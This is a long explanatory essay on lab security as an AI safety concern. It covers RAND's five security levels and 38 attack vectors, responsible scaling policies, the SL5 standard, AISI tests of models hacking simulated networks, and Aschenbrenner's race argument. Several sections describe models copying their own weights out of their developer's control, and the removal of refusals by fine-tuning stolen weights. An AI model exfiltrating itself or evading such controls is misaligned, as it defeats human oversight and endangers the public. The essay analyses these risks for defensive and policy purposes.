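# Why parts of the AI safety community came to treat lab security as central

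## What can be stolen from an AI lab, and why safety researchers began to worry

Lab security is the protection of an AI company's models and research against theft by hackers, spies or the company's own staff. Companies have always had a commercial reason to care about it. Between 2022 and 2025, some people who feared catastrophic harm from AI added a safety reason, arguing that a company cannot keep its models safe if it cannot stop others from stealing them. Three bodies of work advanced the argument. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, set out what it takes to resist attackers of a given strength. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that safety depends on security. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued for lab security mainly on grounds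 of national security and market failure.

### Weights and secrets

A language model consists of an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that engineers choose before training. The weights are numbers that training sets by small adjustments over an enormous quantity of text. The developer stores the weights in a file, and anyone with a copy of that file and enough computing power can run the model.

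Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better or cheaper models, which a lab keeps in its code, documents and employees' heads. Someone who steals them learns how to make the next model but still has to pay for the training, whereas someone who steals weights gets one finished model.

RAND confined its study to weights, partly because they are valuable. To produce the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time), a developer has to pay for chips, data and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs far less, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

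RAND also thought weights were easier to guard than a lab's other assets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources. A frontier model's weights, however, take up terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to read the whole file, since most staff can work through an interface that returns the model's answers without letting them copy the weights.

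Larger files take longer to steal, which gives defenders a better chance to notice. Copying a terabyte over a connection capped at ten megabits a second would take about nine days. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limited outbound bandwidth as part of tightening its security in 2025.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of employees who can read the weights. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) includes a calculation of this risk by the lead author of the RAND study. Suppose fifty employees can read the full weights, and their employer is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36%. With five such employees, it would be about 90%.

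Companies can protect the weights only up to a point, because they sell access to their models over the internet and so must keep the weights on machines with some path to the outside world. Guarding the weights also does not protect algorithmic secrets, which RAND acknowledged as important but left out of its study.

### What theft does to safeguards

The debate starts from the premise that theft undoes safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping people do harm. If someone asks a commercial chatbot for help with a biological weapon, the model's training makes it likely to refuse. A separate program may also check the request and the answer, and block either. The developer keeps a record of the exchange and can close the account.

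Most of this is software and staff around the model. A thief who copies the weights gets none of it and can run the model without any filter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, likewise told the US government that once weights circulate widely, a developer cannot monitor people who run the model themselves.

A stolen model keeps its refusals, because training built them into the weights, but whoever has the file can train it further. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples, can teach the model to comply again. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) estimated that this would "almost certainly" work for less than 1% of the cost of the original training. Better refusals therefore do not solve the problem. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop this kind of company policy, pointed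 out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that even if no user could persuade a model to drop its refusals, anyone who held its weights could still get around them.

The premise doesn't hold if a developer keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model to begin with, because a thief then has to find that knowledge elsewhere and train the model on it. Karnofsky mentions such methods but adds that they have their own difficulties. Anthropic's policy cautiously classified models by their underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not the models would refuse to use them.

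Stealing a model gives an attacker more than "jailbreaking" it, which means getting past its refusals with cleverly worded prompts. Users could still jailbreak the leading models in 2024, but a developer can repair the weakness and ban the user, whereas it has no way to recall a stolen copy. So the better a company's own filters and monitoring become, the more protection a theft would remove.

According to RAND, a thief with the weights file would still need computing power and the model's architecture, though RAND thinks the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, told Rodriguez and Harris that the thief would also need some skill in machine learning, but called all of this "small potatoes" next to the cost of producing the weights.

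That seems right about the architecture and the skill, but computing power is less simple. The price of half a cent per thousand tokens applies to an efficient system, and a terabyte of weights would fill the memory of about thirteen of the standard AI chips of 2024. A criminal gang could rent that many, and would hardly need more to get advice on a single weapon. A government that wanted to run a hundred thousand copies as researchers would need data centres, which it could not get by stealing a file. The premise therefore holds almost completely for misuse, but much less firmly for competition between states.

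Stolen weights also go out of date. Nevo granted that this matters to a rival who wants the best model available, although the theft might still save the rival years of work. It makes no difference to someone who wants to do something terrible that the stolen model can already help with.

### How the worry entered AI safety

In 2019, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser urged people concerned with global catastrophes to take up information security. Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim made the argument more fully in a 2022 forum post, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team, and Heim worked at GovAI, a research group on AI governance.

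Their subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with abilities as broad as a person's, which they thought could cause human extinction if its makers were careless. They expected states to see such a system as a strategic asset and to hack the organisations closest to building it. A successful theft could put AGI into the hands of a less cautious group, and the threat of theft would add to the competitive pressure on everyone else. They worried about who would develop AGI and how hurriedly, and the post hardly mentions filters or refusals.

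Much of the post is about how hard the defence would be. OpenAI's 2020 paper on its GPT-3 model had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the models. The Linux kernel, only one part of the software to be defended, has more than 20 million lines of code. Teenagers had probably hijacked prominent Twitter accounts in 2020, and may also have carried out a more recent break-in at the chip designer NVIDIA. These incidents are analogies, and only the one at NVIDIA involved an AI developer or supplier. The claim that states would go after AGI labs was a forecast. One reader, who had worked at two of the largest technology firms, replied that a company probably could not keep a state out without another state's help. RAND later came to a similar view of the most capable attackers.

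The first well-known loss of a model's weights was a leak rather than a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers whom it approved case by case. In early March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the files spread across the internet. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, this made LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public. Meta stood by its approach to releasing models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that with every model in circulation people were "rolling the dice" on the discovery of a dangerous feature. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the leak also intensified an existing debate about openness, in which some researchers wanted outsiders to be able to examine models for faults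 and critics feared what bad actors would do with the models.

A smaller case followed in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It scored close to GPT-4 on one test. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the head of the French company Mistral blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer, described the model as an old one that Mistral had distributed quite openly, and commented under the upload that the poster might credit the company.

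RAND cites both incidents as evidence that leaks of leading models happen and cannot be reversed. They are weak evidence about espionage, because neither company had guarded its file closely and the most likely culprits were people with permission to have it. Nevo himself did not regard the LLaMA leak as a major security event, since Meta gave the model to almost anyone who asked and meant to publish it anyway. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2. Supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download, thought the alarm was misplaced. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objected to policymakers discussing weights "like munitions rather than a medium". His objection was reasonable for the models of 2023. Anthropic wrote that September that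 merely possessing one of them posed no significant risk of catastrophe.

### Security as a condition

If today's models are harmless to possess but tomorrow's may not be, a company needs a rule for when to strengthen its security. Anthropic introduced such a rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It had already begun to argue publicly that ordinary commercial security would not be enough. Its *Frontier Model Security* (2023), published that July, recommended that no employee have standing access to critical systems and that a colleague approve each request for access.

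The policy uses if-then commitments, which require specific protections if a model has a given dangerous capability. It distinguishes deployment risks, which arise when people use a model, from containment risks, which arise from having the model at all. Theft is a containment risk because a dangerous model is worth stealing even if the company never releases it, so the security has to be in place before training.

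Anthropic committed to testing a model each time its effective computing power grew fourfold, and also every three months. The tests checked for signs of ASL-3, the third AI safety level in its policy. A model reached that level if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help. Anthropic set the tests to trigger somewhat below that level, to leave a margin. If one triggered, training could continue only if the company's security made theft unlikely for criminals and terrorists, and expensive for states. Otherwise Anthropic would pause until it had met that standard or shown that the alarm was false. If a model had already passed the level itself, the company would lock down the weights immediately and consider deleting them. Anthropic drew its list of security measures from the RAND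 study, which was still unpublished.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained the reasoning a week later with an example. METR, an evaluation group then called ARC Evals, had helped to devise the scheme. In the example, a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If its developer could not stop users from getting that help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not stop thieves from taking the weights, it should secure them as well as it could and develop no more models of that kind until its security was good enough to prevent theft.

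That second consequence moved security from the IT department into the safety plan, because a gap in the company's network could now, on paper, halt its main line of research. Anthropic (2026) later described the policy as an internal "forcing function" and credited it with faster work on safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found a commitment to secure model weights in every company policy it studied. But these promises were voluntary, and each company judged whether it had kept its own. Firstpost reported that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, as part of an update that *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) calls the policy's most significant yet.

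### Three different fears

People who call for better lab security have different fears. The company policies of 2023 dealt mainly with misuse, in which a terrorist group or criminal gang obtains a capable model and removes its refusals. The danger depends on what the model can do, and even an old model may be capable enough to cause harm. Keeping out moderately skilled attackers would remove much of this danger.

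Ladish and Heim worried more about losing a lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival. Aschenbrenner later built his case on the same fear. In this scenario, the thief is a state with large resources. It may want the algorithmic secrets as much as the weights, and a stolen model becomes less useful to it each month.

The remaining fear is that a model could escape its developer's control by stealing its own weights. In 2023, METR wrote about guarding against exfiltration (copying weights out of the system meant to hold them) by malicious actors "or potentially even by the model itself". Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model was unlikely to get past even simple security measures. For the level above, it sketched defences that should make theft prohibitively costly for a state, even one with help from many employees and the model. Restricted access and slow outbound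 connections would hinder a model as well as a spy, but the model starts inside the system. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a legal framework for advanced AI that counts both unauthorised exfiltration of weights and a loss of control that kills or injures someone as a "critical safety incident".

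## RAND's five security levels and the attacks behind them

Each of these fears involves a different thief, and a lab that can keep out a criminal gang may not be able to keep out an intelligence service. By the end of 2023 several AI companies had promised to match their security to the danger of their models, but they had no agreed way to specify which measures would stop which attackers. RAND tried to provide one. Its researchers noted that general security frameworks increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements. That works well enough when a company risks only its own money, but badly when a theft would harm outsiders, because two companies can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security takes.

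### Thirty-eight ways in

Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed experts for their RAND report. They give the number as 32 in their methods chapter and 31 in their conclusion. Fourteen of the 32 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security in government, and six were prominent in the security industry. The other six were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs and two specialists in insider threats. The team also read academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage.

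They used this material to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker can get closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, or if several experts told them of cases that had never become public. They also included some newer methods, mainly attacks on AI systems, that most of the experts who commented thought were likely to work.

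The vectors fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, abusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and other ways of reaching isolated data, physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. The vectors range from guessing a password to a military takeover of the building. They also include distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's outputs to copy some of its abilities without taking the file.

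Many successful attacks begin in ordinary places. The thieves who broke into LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. Attackers got into the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

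States have the same tricks and a much larger stock of zero-days, software flaws that neither the vendor nor the security community yet knows about. A single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. A lab can plan for an intruder who has two of them by layering several defences and watching for signs of entry. An intruder with fifty can also break the monitoring software and then the next defence.

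Strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A company may guard its main copy of the weights perfectly and still have them stolen because a researcher left another copy on a less secure server.

### From scores to levels

The team sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on their money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access. Experts then rated how feasible each attack vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each rating represented the rough chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. If a vector targeted a particular defence, the experts assumed that the company had it. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained.

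RAND's researchers showed the experts provisional scores, invited corrections and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. They describe the final numbers as a "center of mass" of opinion because some experts gave ranges or comments and most discussed only a minority of the attack vectors. If an expert said an attack was infeasible but attackers of that class had already carried it out, the researchers set the claim aside.

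Each score covers a single operation, so it understates the danger from attackers who keep trying. For example, if ten independent attempts each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts are seldom independent, because a defender who notices the first may close the route that the others needed.

RAND places a defence against a given vector in the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 for that vector. If a vector scored 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 2 for OC3, the defence would enter at SL3. The rule is cautious, because 2 is still a low score. Eight of the vectors scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher only for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals can ignore those eight, and RAND thought many companies might never have considered them.

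Besides applying the rule, the team added measures that do not target any single attack vector, such as several independent layers of defence, and adjusted each level over repeated rounds of consultation. The scores describe attacks on a company with basic security, so they cannot be used to tell how effective a measure is. The claim that the SL3 measures would stop an OC3 attacker is therefore an expert judgement that nobody had tested by attacking a system with those measures in place.

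### What each level requires

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

| Level | Attacks that the system should withstand | Some characteristic measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1), including those of many hobbyists and of experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; basic security training; regular software updates |
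| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2), who make a moderate effort or do not single out their target | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; physical security keys; external security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3), a class that also takes in well-funded terrorist groups and industrial spies | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy; approval by several people for sensitive access; two independent layers of security |
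| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4), which top states can carry out more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on the rate of output; encryption of weights during use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions (OC5), of which there are only a handful | A completely isolated network for stored weights; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

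SL3 is the first level designed to protect against employees, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment. The measures only partly overlap, and SL3 includes both sets. Passwords and network barriers do little against someone with authorized access, so the company has to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights and let everyone else work only through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. These changes also hinder an outsider who has stolen an employee's login.

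At SL4 the attackers may have many zero-days and techniques years ahead of public knowledge, so the company has to assume they can take over any ordinary machine and switch off any protection running on it. It can therefore no longer rely on software at critical points, and builds the essential limits into specialised hardware. One such measure is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data protected from the rest of the machine even while working on it. The experts overwhelmingly considered it the right next step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use.

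Another safeguard is a physical cap on how fast data can leave. A terabyte file would take about nine days to copy at ten megabits a second and about 93 days at one megabit. Even the slower connection could carry roughly 20,000 words of plain text every second, so a cap could greatly slow a theft without disrupting a chatbot. The cap helps only if it covers every connection and somebody notices the leak in time.

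In 2024 RAND said that no lab could reach SL5. Commercial models have to stay connected to the internet, and no combination of products on the market and standard industry practice could protect a connected system from a determined and capable state. The researchers recommended developing tamper-resistant devices that would run a model without exposing its weights. They left out measures that would need novel research, but many of the ones they included still had to be developed, and some could take years. They expected a company would probably need help from the national security community to implement them all.

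### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and about SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they argued over whether the level should be slightly higher or lower. Above SL3 they disagreed about whether the exercise made sense. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others maintained that no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. The costly measures at the top would be a waste of money if the first group were right and futile if the second were.

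Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. The researchers concluded that a count of known attacks would underestimate what states can do. That inference is sound, but because much of the evidence is secret, outsiders can't check the scores for OC4 and OC5, and the argument about rival states depends on those scores. Expert opinion also varied more about spies, suppliers and physical break-ins than about hacking.

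Experts also disagreed about measures that could disrupt a lab's own work. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the company cut the number of people with access to just the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They disagreed just as sharply about capping output. Supporters thought a cap could prevent theft with little inconvenience, while opponents thought it would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

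### A scale without a required level

RAND's levels help a reader judge which attackers a set of measures would probably stop, but they "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". The study therefore does not support the claim that AI labs must reach SL5. How secure a given model needs to be depends on what it can do, and the researchers called the assessment of large-scale dangers a nascent field. They excluded models whose weights don't need protection, and saw no value in guarding copies of a model its developer has already published.

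The study warned that if AI became much more capable within a few years, sufficient security would require investment well beyond the current trajectory, and that this investment had to start immediately. It did not argue that safety depends on security, but Aschenbrenner, who drew on the study soon afterwards, made that argument.

People from AI safety were nevertheless involved. The experts RAND thanks for their insights include Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, both known for AI alignment research. Holden Karnofsky and Lennart Heim are among those thanked for help with editing, reviewing or strategy. RAND notes in the acknowledgements that not everyone consulted supports every conclusion, so being named is evidence of interest but not of endorsement.

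### Designing for the top level

Two years after the study, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from the labs, government specialists and data centre operators. They describe the attacker as the equivalent of a thousand people whose skills are years ahead of anything public, with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend.

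The draft requires an air-gapped network, with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single building. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence fails, and staff have to carry any larger transfer out on encrypted storage devices. The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold top-level intelligence. Wireless devices are forbidden, windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and nobody may be in the secure area alone.

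This design avoids a problem RAND could not solve in 2024, which is that an isolated network cannot serve paying customers. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own research and earns more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. They also protect research secrets as well as weights, and treat a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, although the first version contains no measures aimed specifically at such a model.

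RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers, and whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an enemy has doctored. If encrypted links between distant sites are not safe against a state, a lab may be unable to train a model across several data centres. Another unsolved problem is that current AI chips are not designed to withstand physical attack.

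The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. In its statement of purpose, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group judged that on the default path AI would probably begin to automate AI research before any lab reached SL5.

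### When skill becomes cheap

In its classes, RAND treats expertise as plentiful among states and scarce among criminals. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published test results that cast doubt on this. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, it reported that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI simulation, of a small and weakly defended network.

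The network in the new test, Zero Energy, was a more serious target. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's builders had modelled the threats to it, reviewed the security of its design and planted no way in. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), so an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

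Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop it from helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI's customers would face those safeguards, but someone running an open-weight model would not. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025, though it cautioned that they might take longer to match more recent advances.

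Other evidence suggests that models still can't do the hardest work. The security firm Irregular tests them on real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reported that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. Criminals are using AI mostly to do familiar things faster. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited a new kind of weakness. The NCSC nonetheless wrote in December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

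The five classes can still apply despite this, because RAND defined them by the capacity behind an operation rather than by who carries it out. A gang that can do what only a state could do in 2024 belongs to a higher class, and a lab would need a higher security level to keep it out. The feasibility scores could go out of date more easily, because they recorded what experts thought each class could do at the time. The researchers warned that some scores might change substantially.

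The single scale may also become less accurate, because it assumes that attackers gain money, skill, staff and access together, whereas a capable model mainly adds skill with software. It cannot break into an office or place a spy on the staff. Fifteen of the 38 vectors belong to the four categories of ordinary hacking, and a gang with a strong model might operate at OC4 in those categories while remaining at OC3 or below in the others. A lab facing such a gang would need SL4's hardware protections well before it needed SL4's defences against spies. A thief who stole the weights of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could also use the model to attack another lab.

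## Aschenbrenner's argument that theft would leave no time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner was most afraid of a thief who would use a stolen model to build better ones. According to Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he was an initial member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and has said that OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, repeats the point that a thief can get round a model's safeguards, but its main argument is about time. It has five premises:

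1. AI that can do the work of AI researchers may exist within years. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner called AGI in three or four years a real possibility. He expected it to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems until they reach superintelligence, far beyond human ability.
2. A country that steals the weights of an automated researcher can start its own intelligence explosion, even if it was far behind before.
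3. The country in the lead then has to race. Aschenbrenner thought China might well skip safety precautions, and that the United States would have to take enormous risks to stay ahead.
4. A lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety work, while a lead of one to two months leaves none.
5. Security that could stop a determined state takes years to build.

Aschenbrenner concluded that the labs had to start improving their security immediately, and that if they failed, almost no other work on AI safety would matter.

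### Timing and computing power

Critics first disputed the 2027 date. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, cited a survey in which AI researchers estimated a 50 percent chance of automating complex work such as their own by 2060. It argued that even a ten-year delay would allow progress on safety research and on trust between governments, and that nobody would need to take desperate measures to win a race by 2027.

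That survey's forecasts now look much too slow. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which noted that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research. The signatories were asking for help slowing down, so they had little reason to exaggerate to boost sales.

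The claim about what a thief could do is weaker, because automated researchers need chips to run on. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power. With a tenth of the chips, a thief could run roughly a tenth as many copies of the stolen researcher and give them a tenth as much computing power for experiments. On these figures, the thief would have the same model but do research more slowly, whereas Aschenbrenner wrote that any American lead "would vanish".

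Aschenbrenner answered that China may be able to "brutely outbuild" the United States in power stations and data centres, and might also be less cautious. If so, China could win with models that only equal American ones. His argument therefore depends on a forecast about construction as well as one about AI.

### What a lead is for

In a note to the chapter, Aschenbrenner gives examples of how a country might use its lead. It could spend an extra six months on alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), or use its AI to develop defences against a newly invented weapon. Officials might also need the time to make good decisions.

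The actual lead falls between his two cases. Epoch AI, a research group, published an estimate in January that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited it in testimony to a House committee. A seven-month lead would cover Aschenbrenner's six months of alignment research and leave only about one month for errors and anything else he wanted to do.

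Whether six months would help depends on how hard alignment is. One reader of the essay noticed that Aschenbrenner thinks researchers could solve alignment in months, given enough of a lead, and saw this as Aschenbrenner's real disagreement with more pessimistic people in AI safety. People who expect alignment to take decades would see little benefit in even a two-year lead.

A lead also helps safety only if somebody uses it for safety, and no single company controls a country's lead. If two American labs are a few weeks apart, neither can stop for six months without falling behind the other, however far behind China is. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter acknowledged this problem and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. Aschenbrenner's solution was a single national project, which could at least decide to pause. According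 to Dubach, he expected the state to absorb the leading labs by 2027 or 2028. In December 2026 the labs were still competing companies.

Much safety work does not need a large lead. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would set the United States back perhaps 1–2% in its race with China. Companies with a lead of only weeks could meet those demands. Theft would rule out slower measures, such as a long halt at the most dangerous moment, but companies and governments have shown the least sign of choosing those.

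### Why he wanted to start at once

The premise about preparation has held up well. Aschenbrenner expected that securing model weights would require new hardware, redesigned data centres, and several rounds of trial and correction. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 fits that expectation. If automated researchers arrive before that security is ready, a lab has to choose between continuing with a model it cannot protect and waiting while its rivals catch up.

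Some people in the industry replied that strict security would slow American research too much. Aschenbrenner thought competition gave each lab a reason to resist the slowdown, but that the country would be better off if its labs worked at 90% speed than if all their advances leaked. He also thought that tightening security step by step would do less harm than a sudden crackdown later.

The comparison assumes that the security works. A lab could slow down by 10% and still lose its secrets, and some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 doubted that any system could seriously obstruct a top-priority state operation. Aschenbrenner was hopeful because he thought China probably did not yet take AGI seriously enough to mount such an operation, so labs would only have to stay ahead of Chinese espionage as it intensified.

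### Secrets before weights

Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets needed protection even sooner than weights. In 2024, stealing GPT-4 would not have helped China much. But the labs were running short of internet text to train on and were developing ways around that limit, such as reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. A rival who learned such a method in 2024 could use it in every later model.

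Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms made computing power about three times as productive each year. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, a lead that "could easily be worth 10x-100x compute". By comparison, he estimated that American export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' costs perhaps threefold.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study of the same assets (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is a nearly threefold gain each year, close to Aschenbrenner's rate. At that pace, a lead of *t* months in methods is equivalent to having 2^(*t*/8) times as much computing power. A seven-month lead gives an advantage of only 1.8 times, while a tenfold advantage takes a lead of about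 27 months and a hundredfold advantage about 53.

So his rate is sound, but his total depends on a lead of more than two years at the low end and more than four at the high end. With tight secrecy, the gap in methods might be much wider than seven months, because that figure compares finished models and already reflects whatever Chinese companies learned from leaks, copying and published papers. He also counted improvements made after the main training, which the efficiency estimate mostly leaves out. The lower total is therefore possible, but the higher one requires an unusually long period in which nobody else makes the same discoveries.

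Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that some insights could be worth more than any single model, because their owner can use them repeatedly. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A company that had stolen this technique before it was published would not have gained a finished model, but it could have improved every model it trained afterwards, provided it had chips, data and skilled engineers. A criminal gang can do harm with stolen weights but has little use for a training method, except to sell it.

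In the same example, secrecy would have left other companies with models that were harder to control, because feedback training helps to align models as well as making them more useful. RAND takes no position on which insights a lab should protect. Aschenbrenner hardly discusses whether a lab might do more for safety by publishing a method than by hiding it.

Secrets are also harder to guard. The team, which consulted 20 experts, lists 44 attack vectors, including questioning by a friendly stranger and a glance over someone's shoulder. A cap on outgoing data can delay the theft of a terabyte file for days, but it cannot stop a researcher from explaining an idea at a party. At RAND's highest security level for insights, staff cannot work remotely or move between the most sensitive projects, and they may have to live on site. Most of the experts with an intelligence background considered the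 strongest physical protections essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these protections were worth the money.

Aschenbrenner was more hopeful. He thought only dozens of people at a lab needed to know the key details of a given breakthrough, and he pointed to trading firms that keep secrets an employee could reveal in an hour. But those firms mainly have to guard against other traders, while he was asking labs to guard against an intelligence service.

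### Fermi's graphite

Aschenbrenner used an example from nuclear physics to show what secrecy could achieve. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish research on fission, in case Germany used it to build a bomb. Most refused, because secrecy went against their idea of science. In the autumn of 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it might work in a reactor. When Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed.

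Early in 1941 Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Heidelberg and got it wrong. Without Fermi's figure to check against, the Germans rejected graphite and turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this choice "ultimately doomed" their project.

The story supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a single small result can be valuable, and that scientists may have to keep it secret before its importance is obvious to everyone. It is much weaker evidence that secrecy preserves a lead. Fermi's silence mattered because Bothe made a mistake, and it would not have held back a rival who measured correctly. Fermi also only had to avoid publishing, whereas Aschenbrenner wants labs to withstand spies. Soviet agents later obtained bomb designs from Los Alamos despite far stricter secrecy.

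### Does the argument help to cause the race?

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay from July 2024, draws a different lesson from the atomic bomb. It points out that the Manhattan Project continued after the German project had failed. The Americans did not use their lead to slow down. Scientists who wanted international control of atomic energy lost influence once the national security establishment took over the issue.

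The essay relies on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the audience agrees. People then accept measures they would normally reject. For example, many people would expect a country to bomb a neighbour whose missile killed five of its people, but nobody expects it to bomb a neighbour's power station because pollution from the station kills ten of its people a year.

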